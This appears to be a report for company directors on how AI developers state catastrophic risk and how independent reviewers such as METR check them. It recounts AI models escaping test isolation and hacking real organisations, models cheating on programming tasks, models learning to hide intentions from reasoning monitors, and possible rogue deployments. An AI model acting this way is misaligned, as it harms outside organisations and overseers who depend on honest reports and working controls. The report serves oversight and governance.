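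Defining probability terms helps readers less than intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 10% or less. David Budescu and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries read the panel's statements. They reported in 2014 that readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended, so readers tended to think unlikely events were more probable than the scientists meant. Their estimates improved when the numerical range appeared next to the term.

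The position of the numbers matters too. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the American intelligence agencies' definitions on 924 people. People's interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time without definitions and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after each word. A link to a table of definitions made little difference, so a glossary at the back of a board paper probably wouldn't either.

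Official definitions also conflict. American intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for probabilities from 5% to 20%, so an event with a 15% chance is very unlikely by their standard but not by the IPCC's. A director who has worked in government could easily apply one of these scales to a paper that uses another.

People also interpret probability phrases differently depending on the event. Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome was more severe. Thomas Wallsten and colleagues found in 1986 that people read a phrase as a lower probability when they thought the event was rare. An AI catastrophe would be both severe and unprecedented, so it is hard to guess whether directors would read a phrase as a higher or lower probability.

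"Low risk" is vaguer than "unlikely" because it combines probability with harm. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction and a one-in-ten chance of a minor security breach could both be called low. Without strict definitions, Mowshowitz was inclined to rate the misalignment risk "medium" after reading the August report.

The executive summary of Anthropic's June system card for Mythos 5 mistakenly gave the alignment risk as "low", while the body gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25. Anyone who read only the original summary would have thought the rating had risen about two months before it did.

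### Threshold findings at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly report whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI said it was treating the reasoning version as "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A year later, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities.

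Directors can act on a finding like this more easily than on a rating, because it shows which safeguards must now be in place. However, it can hide how strong the evidence is. If tests leave a 30% chance that a model is above the threshold, a company that acts on suspicion will report that the model has crossed it, while a company that requires proof will report that it hasn't. The second company's directors would hear a more comforting result from the same evidence.

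Google DeepMind sets a warning level below each critical capability level. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any critical level but had passed the warning level for cyberattacks, which meant that a model released in the next few months might reach the critical level. A warning like this gives a board some idea of how close a model is to the critical level, and time to ask whether the safeguards will be ready.

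A company can also change the threshold itself. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make novel chemical or biological weapons. In June, it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" such groups, and called its finding that the model had not crossed the threshold "a much less clear judgment" than before. Between the February and August reports, according to The Next Web, Anthropic changed the threshold from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic found each time that the threshold had not been crossed, even though its view of the danger had changed a great deal.

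The new wording may well be better because it describes a more specific danger. Mowshowitz thought that danger was a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring other routes to a novel weapon. When wording changes like this, a board can ask for each new model's result under both the old and new wording.

Risk can also be low when a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold for automated research. These views are compatible because Anthropic uses that threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, as a possible early warning of a far more extreme danger, in which AI research speeds itself up until a single year brings a gain equivalent to at least a thousandfold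 increase in scale.

### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

Anthropic's February report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The safeguards it listed included classifiers, automatic filters meant to block requests for help with such weapons. From May 2025 until April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. The February report did not consider those platforms as a source of risk.

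The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access, and they generated the 133 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in August. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic thought such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logs that reviewers relied on, so the usual checks could not have revealed that the filters were off.

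After Anthropic learned of the gap, it had a model search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers so that the company can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

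This is good evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against a single careful attacker. Anthropic thought that a red-teaming job would have given an attacker access, and a dangerous request from someone in that job would have looked like ordinary work. The 30 conversations that were read were all clean, but at 95% confidence the full group of 378 could still contain up to about 34 bad ones. The model that did the search could also have missed some. Reading the other 348 conversations would take a small team a few days and would resolve much more of the uncertainty than another statement that misuse was unlikely.

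Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still changed its February rating retrospectively from "very low" to "low", and concluded that other gaps it didn't know about were more likely than it had thought. That seems right, because the missing filters are evidence about how well the company knows its own systems, and all of its ratings depend on that knowledge.

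A second failure occurred on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use its models for other purposes. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and found that nobody had taken customer data or copied the models.

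### Evaluations that reached real organisations

Risk estimates usually treat tests as a source of evidence, but in 2026 tests also caused harm. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

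OpenAI's safety framework was poorly suited to an incident during testing because it required safeguards at that stage only for models rated "Critical", and OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating. The company did isolate its tests, but the isolation failed.

Anthropic believed its models were working in a simulation with no internet access, and told them so. A setup mistake left the models connected to the internet. They also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the public products, as is normal in such tests. The safety of the tests and the meaning of their results both depended on isolation that nobody had checked well enough.

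Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, counted six harmful runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a team that ran 300 tests would have a 1.3% chance of seeing at least one. A board could therefore have received an honest report that a conduct test found no harmful runs while the company's records already contained incidents like these.

Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic about the delay in detecting the incidents. His office noted that the earliest incident known at that point, from April, had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it.

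The delay turned out to be longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the July search had missed. Staff found it about seven months after it happened, in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of the February report. In April, Anthropic had cited the absence of warning signs in earlier models, including Opus 4.6, as evidence that Mythos Preview was unlikely to have dangerous hidden goals.

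The January incident weakens that argument's premise that staff would have noticed a warning sign. It doesn't refute the argument, because the model was carrying out an assigned task and had been told that its targets were not real. A clean record cuts the odds of misalignment by a factor of ten if staff would notice signs of a misaligned model 90% of the time, but only by a factor of two if they would notice half the time. Anthropic could therefore have needed to raise its estimate of the risk even if all its observations still held.

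Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, from training as well as testing. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but with only four known incidents to test it on, the search could be catching as few as 47% of such incidents, at 95% confidence. The true figure could be even lower if these four were easier to find than others, and they probably were, since earlier searches had already found them.

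Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in order to complete a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards, but a board that had seen them there might reasonably have assumed that they mattered only in tests.

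Mowshowitz thought the events at OpenAI showed a weakness in Anthropic's threat model too, because much of the harm was incidental to what the models were trying to do, while Anthropic's eight routes mostly describe deliberate sabotage. Anthropic's April definition did include harm caused as a side effect of misaligned behaviour, but the list of routes makes such harm easy to overlook. A company that checks its safeguards against the list may not test them against an AI system that is simply determined to finish its task.

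### The case for publishing errors

None of these failures is known to have led to a catastrophe. Most of what is known about them comes from the companies' own disclosures, and Anthropic published more than it had to. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the Risk Reports but came to value them for this reason, and he found the August report moderately reassuring despite disagreeing with many of its arguments. Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. Anthropic had already done so itself in response to OpenAI's disclosure.

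Judging companies by how many errors they publish would penalise those that search hardest. Suppose two companies each have ten serious gaps. One searches thoroughly and publishes six, while the other barely searches and publishes one. The first looks six times worse, although it has four gaps left to find and the other has nine. If directors respond to each disclosure by blaming the people who made it, they will probably get fewer disclosures without reducing the number of gaps.

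Anthropic's openness is only limited evidence of its competence, though. An outside tip exposed the contractors' misuse, OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that found the first three test incidents, and the fourth was discovered because METR needed transcripts. Anthropic's routine monitoring found none of these. The company also withheld one incident entirely from the public August report. Mythos 5 wrote in its review of the draft that this incident was among the most informative about alignment and that Anthropic could have published it in abstract form.

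The same review called one section of the report "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic said the criticism was fair and would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but published the report anyway. A board can give management that time by postponing the decision that depends on the report. The board can also have someone plant a few realistic failures in the company's records without telling the monitoring team, then ask how many the team found and how long it took.

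## Findings and independence of outside reviewers

Several failures that Anthropic's own monitoring missed came to light because of outsiders, so a board has good reason to want outside reviewers to check the company's risk ratings. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments repeatedly since October 2025, generally agreeing with the ratings but criticising the arguments behind them. How much that agreement should reassure a director depends on what METR saw, how much time it had, and what Anthropic could do if it disliked the result.

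### A "very low" rating from 16 survey answers

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

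METR obtained the survey questions and found that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who saw a 45% chance and one who saw a 0.1% chance would both have picked it. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 45%, Anthropic could have reported the same result. A survey with these options can't rule out the capability, which is what Anthropic was using it to do. The chance of a catastrophe would still be far lower than the chance of replacing a researcher.

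Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card that five of the 16 gave a different answer at first. Three said the replacement was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic messaged these five directly, then wrote that they had been "forecasting an easier or different threshold" or had lowered their opinion of the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed anyone hard, but it thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

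Checking answers only with the people who gave alarming ones biases the result, even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose 4 of 16 people really think a model meets a threshold, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six people then answer yes, three of them by mistake. If the company checks with only those six, it corrects the three mistaken answers and reports three, because it never finds the person who meant yes but answered no. Checking with everyone would give the correct total of four.

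One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a no. In its original review, METR treated the miscount as a significant problem. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer. METR dropped the point from a second version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR published both versions and recommended the original.

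METR also disliked the survey's framing. Staff read in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule the capability in or out, and a heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the framing and the small sample minor issues. It was more worried about whether staff can judge AI's effect on their own work at all, because programmers in its 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed.

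The argument also had a flaw that a better survey would not have fixed. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that progress could speed up dramatically before full automation, for example if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. If AI did 90% of the work in almost no time and people still did the other 10%, research could go nearly ten times as fast, provided computing power did not limit it.

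METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. METR wrote that if it had only the original report's evidence, it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion. If directors heard only that METR agreed, they would think the company's argument had passed inspection. They also need to know that METR found the evidence inadequate, though that finding alone might make them think the model was dangerous.

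A summary for directors would probably have kept the rating and the statement that no participant thought the model met the threshold. It would have left out that the lowest answer option went up to 50%, that five people first chose a different option, that Anthropic followed up only with those five, and that one of them never gave a direct answer. Even a director who read the whole February report could have missed these facts. The five original answers were in the system card, and METR learned about the answer options and the lack of a direct answer from private correspondence with Anthropic.

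The review also came late. METR received the supporting material on March 6 and finished on April 27. By the time the review was published in May, Anthropic had already assessed Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review did not cover. Its recommendations were still useful for the next survey, and included an answer option for chances below 1%, neutral wording, a larger sample, and measures that don't depend on staff opinion, such as how quickly the company's algorithms are becoming more efficient.

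### What private questions revealed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the clearest example of a reviewer correcting a company's facts. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment depended on. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep the intentions but learn not to write them down, and a monitor that reads its reasoning will then miss them.

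Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A director should expect some of management's assurances to fail in this way, because people can sincerely vouch for something that nobody has checked recently.

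METR also wanted to test the checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Anthropic had overstated how well it could rule out the effects of evaluation awareness on its alignment tests.

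METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 raised the same doubt in March 2026. METR accepted the overall risk rating of "very low but not negligible", but said it was "uncertain" about one of the four main claims behind it, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR already knew of bad behaviour that those tests had not caught. On one set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs.

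In its March review, METR also criticised the survey of 16 staff, two months before its fuller account of the survey. Anthropic had used the survey as evidence of the limits of Opus 4.6's capabilities in its arguments about sabotage and automated research. Directors who saw "very low" in both places could easily have taken them for two separate reassurances, although the same badly worded question supported both. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its staff's sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, instead of 10%.

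METR acknowledged that its confidence depended partly on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without major incidents. At the time, neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the January test incident involving an early version of the model. That incident doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use, but it weakens the inference because METR was relying partly on Anthropic and others to notice incidents.

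By autumn 2026 METR had access to much more information. Its November review of Anthropic's August report drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In that review, METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold for automated research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

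Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. This makes the redactions a more serious problem for readers, who have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts could reasonably differ. Directors can ask to see the redacted evidence, using METR's table of what it could and could not discuss to decide what to request. Because they owe the company confidentiality, management has little reason to give them only the public version.

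### Four companies and no probabilities

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR combined this evidence with its own tests.

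METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

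A board would have trouble acting on this conclusion because it has no probability attached. "Plausibly" could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and a board should respond differently to each. METR may have had good reasons to avoid numbers, since nobody has a track record of forecasting rogue deployments. It could still have given a wide range, or described what it would expect to see if the chance were high. METR also took care not to invite comparisons between the companies, so directors at Meta, for example, can't tell from the public summary whether their company is better or worse protected than the others.

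Directors of the four participating companies can get a more specific answer, because METR wrote a private report for each company before it wrote the public one. Each board should have its company's private report and a list of anything management asked METR to remove.

METR acknowledged weaknesses in the arrangement. No company could block the public report, but any company could have left silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether others began and dropped out. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR noted this only when it thought the redactions were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and a reader commented beneath the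 summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

### The terms of each review

A reviewer can be independent in some respects and not in others. METR's terms also varied a good deal between projects. For example, when METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR added a small number of its own tests. It drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, and METR signed off on the final text.

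| METR's review | What it saw | Timing | Company's control over publication | Text or raw evidence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted report, internal criticism, written answers, one staff interview | August 20 to October 28 | Checked the text; changed nothing | Report and some evidence |
| March 2026, sabotage | Unredacted report, internal criticism, answers to more than two dozen questions | February 11 to March 4 | Veto and redaction; METR reworded one point | Report and some evidence |
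| May 2026, automated research | Report, private supplement, survey questions | March 6 to April 27 | Veto and redaction; used neither | Report and some evidence |
| May 2026, four companies | Internal models, unedited reasoning, private information | Covered February 16 to March 16 | No veto; could redact or withdraw | Raw evidence and METR's tests |
| September 2026, Mythos 5.1 | Benchmark scores, questionnaire, one interview, the model | 10 business days with the model | Could edit the summary | Mostly company results |
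| October 2026, misalignment | Internal Risk Report only | Published October 20 | Veto and redaction; used neither | Finished text |
| November 2026, automated research | Private report and extensive internal data | Published November 5 | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Raw evidence |

Anthropic brought in METR for all the reviews of Anthropic's own reports and models, while METR designed the four-company exercise and invited firms to join. Payment seems to be less of a problem for METR's independence than companies choosing their own reviewer. METR described the Mythos 5.1 work as unpaid, and its accounts of the October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026 reviews mention no fee. It relies on donors, though it has also accepted free model access and computing credits from AI companies. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A board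 could still ask whether any large donor owns shares in the company under review.

The best evidence on how to choose and pay reviewers comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who chose the auditor. Also, nobody can check a catastrophic risk rating by repeating a measurement, which probably makes it easier for a friendly reviewer to be generous.

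Anthropic never used its veto over the published reviews, but readers would see only published reviews even if it had blocked others. Suppose six of ten reviews are favourable and four are critical, and a company blocks half of the critical ones. The public then sees six favourable reviews out of eight and thinks the company is doing better than it is. Anthropic reduced this risk for the March and May reviews by letting METR say publicly that it was working on them, so people would have noticed if a review had never appeared. METR was trying to get rid of general vetoes and wanted publication checks to cover only redactions.

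A veto can also influence a review that the company approves, because the reviewer knows about it while writing. Readers can't see this influence in the published text, but directors could look for it by comparing drafts, which is another reason for METR to publish both an original and an updated version, as it does. In October 2025, revisions to Anthropic's report and to the review reduced METR's list from 17 minor and six significant issues to nine minor and three significant ones, though a few of the remaining issues were new. Readers of the final version would see a better report but learn less about the quality of the company's first attempt.

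Whether reviewers examine raw evidence or only read a finished text probably matters more than the veto. Jurkovic and colleagues called their October 2026 review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. A careful reader can find a bad inference in such a report, but can't find a false premise unless it conflicts with something else in the report. No reader of the February report could have discovered the missing biological filters. By contrast, Anthropic found the fourth intrusion by its models because METR needed raw transcripts.

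### Access like an employee's

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

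Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving this access to a METR team. It also listed SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which rules out those who own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

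Anthropic gave the six METR staff equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions of some sensitive information. METR published its two November reports three weeks after the announcement. One was heavily redacted, which suggests that the argument is no longer about whether METR may publish its verdict, but about how much of the evidence it may publish.

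Six people also can't read much of a company's records. If six evaluators each read one transcript a minute for eight hours every working day, they would need about 13 years to read the 9.2 million that Anthropic flagged in its search for incidents. They will have to rely on AI to search the records, and if they use the company's own models, they should test those searches on planted examples before trusting a search that finds nothing.

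METR has also worked with OpenAI, investigating the Hugging Face incident and evaluating the GPT-5.6 Sol model before its release. Neither project is the same as a permanent team inside the company. OpenAI's directors could ask management whether any evaluator now has continuous access, which records are excluded, and who can end the arrangement.

### Government institutes and commercial firms

A government institute doesn't depend on AI companies for funding, and it may have information about terrorists or foreign spies that a nonprofit can't get. The British institute, AISI, tests models itself instead of only reviewing what companies write. It publicly reported Mythos 5's unauthorised actions during one of its own tests, as Anthropic recounted in August, even though the disclosure was awkward for AISI, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

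However, AISI has generally depended on companies' voluntary cooperation to test models before release, so it also has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country may not welcome a harsh report, and an institute's priorities can change with the government. An institute may also have security reasons to give management only part of what it knows, so a board should not assume that a public body will tell it everything.

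Commercial evaluators can usually hire more people quickly and are used to meeting deadlines. Their weakness is that they want the company to hire them again. A fee of $10 million (an invented figure) would be under 0.02% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion, but it could keep a small testing firm in business. A large firm may have other interests, however. Accenture formed a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, so it benefits when customers trust the model it is evaluating. Directors could reasonably ask how Anthropic reconciles that partnership with its own rule on independence.

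An outside tester can still be careless. A single outside partner built the misconfigured evaluations behind all four of Anthropic's incidents. If several developers use the same supplier, their boards could all receive reassuring results from the same faulty test. After these incidents, METR scanned its own evaluations, and its first search found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

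### Working closely and keeping a distance

Reviewers who work closely with a company learn facts that a distant reviewer would probably never get. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) described how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent to test the company's monitoring software. The researcher found weaknesses, though METR judged that current models would find them very hard to exploit. Staff may also volunteer problems to people they know and trust, and a reviewer who understands how the company works will ask better questions.

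The same familiarity makes it harder to deliver bad news. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants. He also objects that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The comparison with bank supervisors is weak on this last point, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

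Giving a reviewer more access also creates more places where secrets can leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. The incidents are a decent reason to let outsiders read the most sensitive material only on the company's own equipment, as the METR team at Anthropic can, but a weak reason to withhold that material altogether.

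Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views instead of trusting a verdict. Close relationships would then be less of a problem, because an overly friendly evaluator would be easier to spot. Competitors could also learn which safeguards work, which they often can't discuss with each other privately. Cotra thinks AI companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so she would rather have outsiders investigate important questions than check a company's argument line by line.

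This seems right, but the evidence that outsiders most need is often what a company most wants to keep from its rivals, as the November redactions showed. The board, unlike the public, can have its own adviser read the unredacted evidence and say whether METR's conclusions follow from it. The adviser could be blunt, because they would not need METR's access to staff or its good relations with management.

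Directors have a model for this in financial auditing. American law makes the audit committee of a listed company's board responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing its auditor, and these committees routinely meet the auditor without executives present. Once Anthropic is listed, its directors will have this authority over its auditor, but its safety policy only has them consulted about the choice of outside reviewers for catastrophic risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more say, though according to Mowshowitz it had not requested a review of the August report. The board can invite METR to a meeting and ask which of management's answers it was unable to check, without waiting for the Trust or a change in the policy.

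## What directors and staff disclosed in disputes at AI companies

Directors of AI companies rarely describe in public what management tells them about risk. Most of the evidence comes from disputes, in which former directors, executives and researchers gave accounts on podcasts, in open letters or under oath. They were present for the events they describe, but each saw only part of them, and most had something to gain or defend. They allege that directors lacked facts on which a risk estimate would depend, such as whether a safety review had taken place. None of them describes anyone giving a board a falsified probability of catastrophe.

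The more likely a witness would be to make an accusation if it were false, the less it should change a director's mind. If a witness would always make a true accusation and would make a false one half the time, the accusation only doubles the odds that it is true. A second witness of the same kind doubles the odds again only if the two have not influenced each other, and former colleagues who went through a crisis together usually have.

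### The removal of OpenAI's chief executive

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. At the time, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, according to Silicon UK. Four days later the company decided to rehire him. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the four directors who had voted to remove him, left the board.

In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright (Fortune, 2024). For example, she said that directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

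Helen Toner's most important claim for a board that relies on risk estimates was that Altman gave directors inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, according to the transcript in *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*. She said this made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

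Inaccurate information of this kind can distort a risk estimate without anyone giving a false probability. For example, if a review catches 90% of serious flaws but one model in five skips it (invented figures), 28% of the flaws get through, while directors who think every model is reviewed would expect 10%. Toner did not identify the processes or explain what Altman got wrong about them, so outsiders can't tell how large the error was.

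The ChatGPT example is more specific, but it is also easier to find an innocent explanation for it. People who discussed the transcript online pointed out that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT internally as a "low-key research preview". One cited Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, who noted that developers could use its underlying model from March 2022, eight months before the launch. Management may therefore have thought the launch too minor to mention to the board. However, if directors hear only about the launches that management considers important, they can't correct management when it misjudges a launch's importance.

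OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the events. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. The summary that OpenAI published in March 2024 attributed Altman's removal to a loss of trust. WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement had accurately recounted its reasons, and that its decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It also found that the directors had acted within their authority but in a hurry, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that his conduct did not require his removal.

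These findings about why the directors acted and Toner's claim about the accuracy of their information could both be right. A director can have no particular worry about a product and still stop believing the person who describes how the company checks it. The summary neither confirms nor rejects her claim about safety processes. The full report might settle the question, but OpenAI did not publish it, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

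Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, told reporters that the matter was "simply a breakdown in trust". But a board that doesn't trust its chief executive can't rely on any risk rating he approves. Toner and McCauley had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to a joint statement in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024). When Toner later gave her examples, OpenAI said it was "disappointed" that she "continues to revisit these issues", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*.

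The new board also had a stake in the review. The company had rehired Altman before the review began, so a harsh finding would have meant reopening that decision. But Ilya Sutskever, the director and chief scientist who had pushed for Altman's removal, later testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Larry Summers, the directors who hired the firm.

After the review, the board set up an anonymous hotline for all employees and contractors to report problems. People use a hotline only when they think there is something to report, so directors would not have learned from it about a product launch that staff considered routine.

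### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a rival AI developer, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The case produced sworn testimony from several people who had dealt with the 2023 board. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, without ruling on their merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against what the witnesses said about the board.

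Shivon Zilis, another former director, supported Toner's account of the ChatGPT launch. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, so she had an obvious reason to help his case. Toner had a different reason to criticise Altman, because she had her own vote to remove him to defend. Their agreement is therefore better evidence than matching statements from two of Musk's allies, though they served on the same board and may have discussed the launch at the time.

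Toner's deposition suggested that the launch was not an exception. She testified that she "was used to the board not being very informed about things," according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. McCauley testified that directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, Piedmont Exedra reported.

Even complete information might not have given the directors a good estimate of risk. Toner also compared making AI models to alchemy, said there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety, and described the methods of OpenAI's internal safety board as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If she was right, directors who had read all of the safety board's papers would have learned mainly how little anyone knew, but that would still have been useful to know before they approved anything.

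Altman told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," KVIA reported. His intentions matter much more in deciding whether to dismiss him than they do to the accuracy of a risk estimate, because a director who wrongly believes a safety review took place makes the same mistake whether the chief executive lied, forgot or misunderstood.

#### A memo based on second-hand evidence

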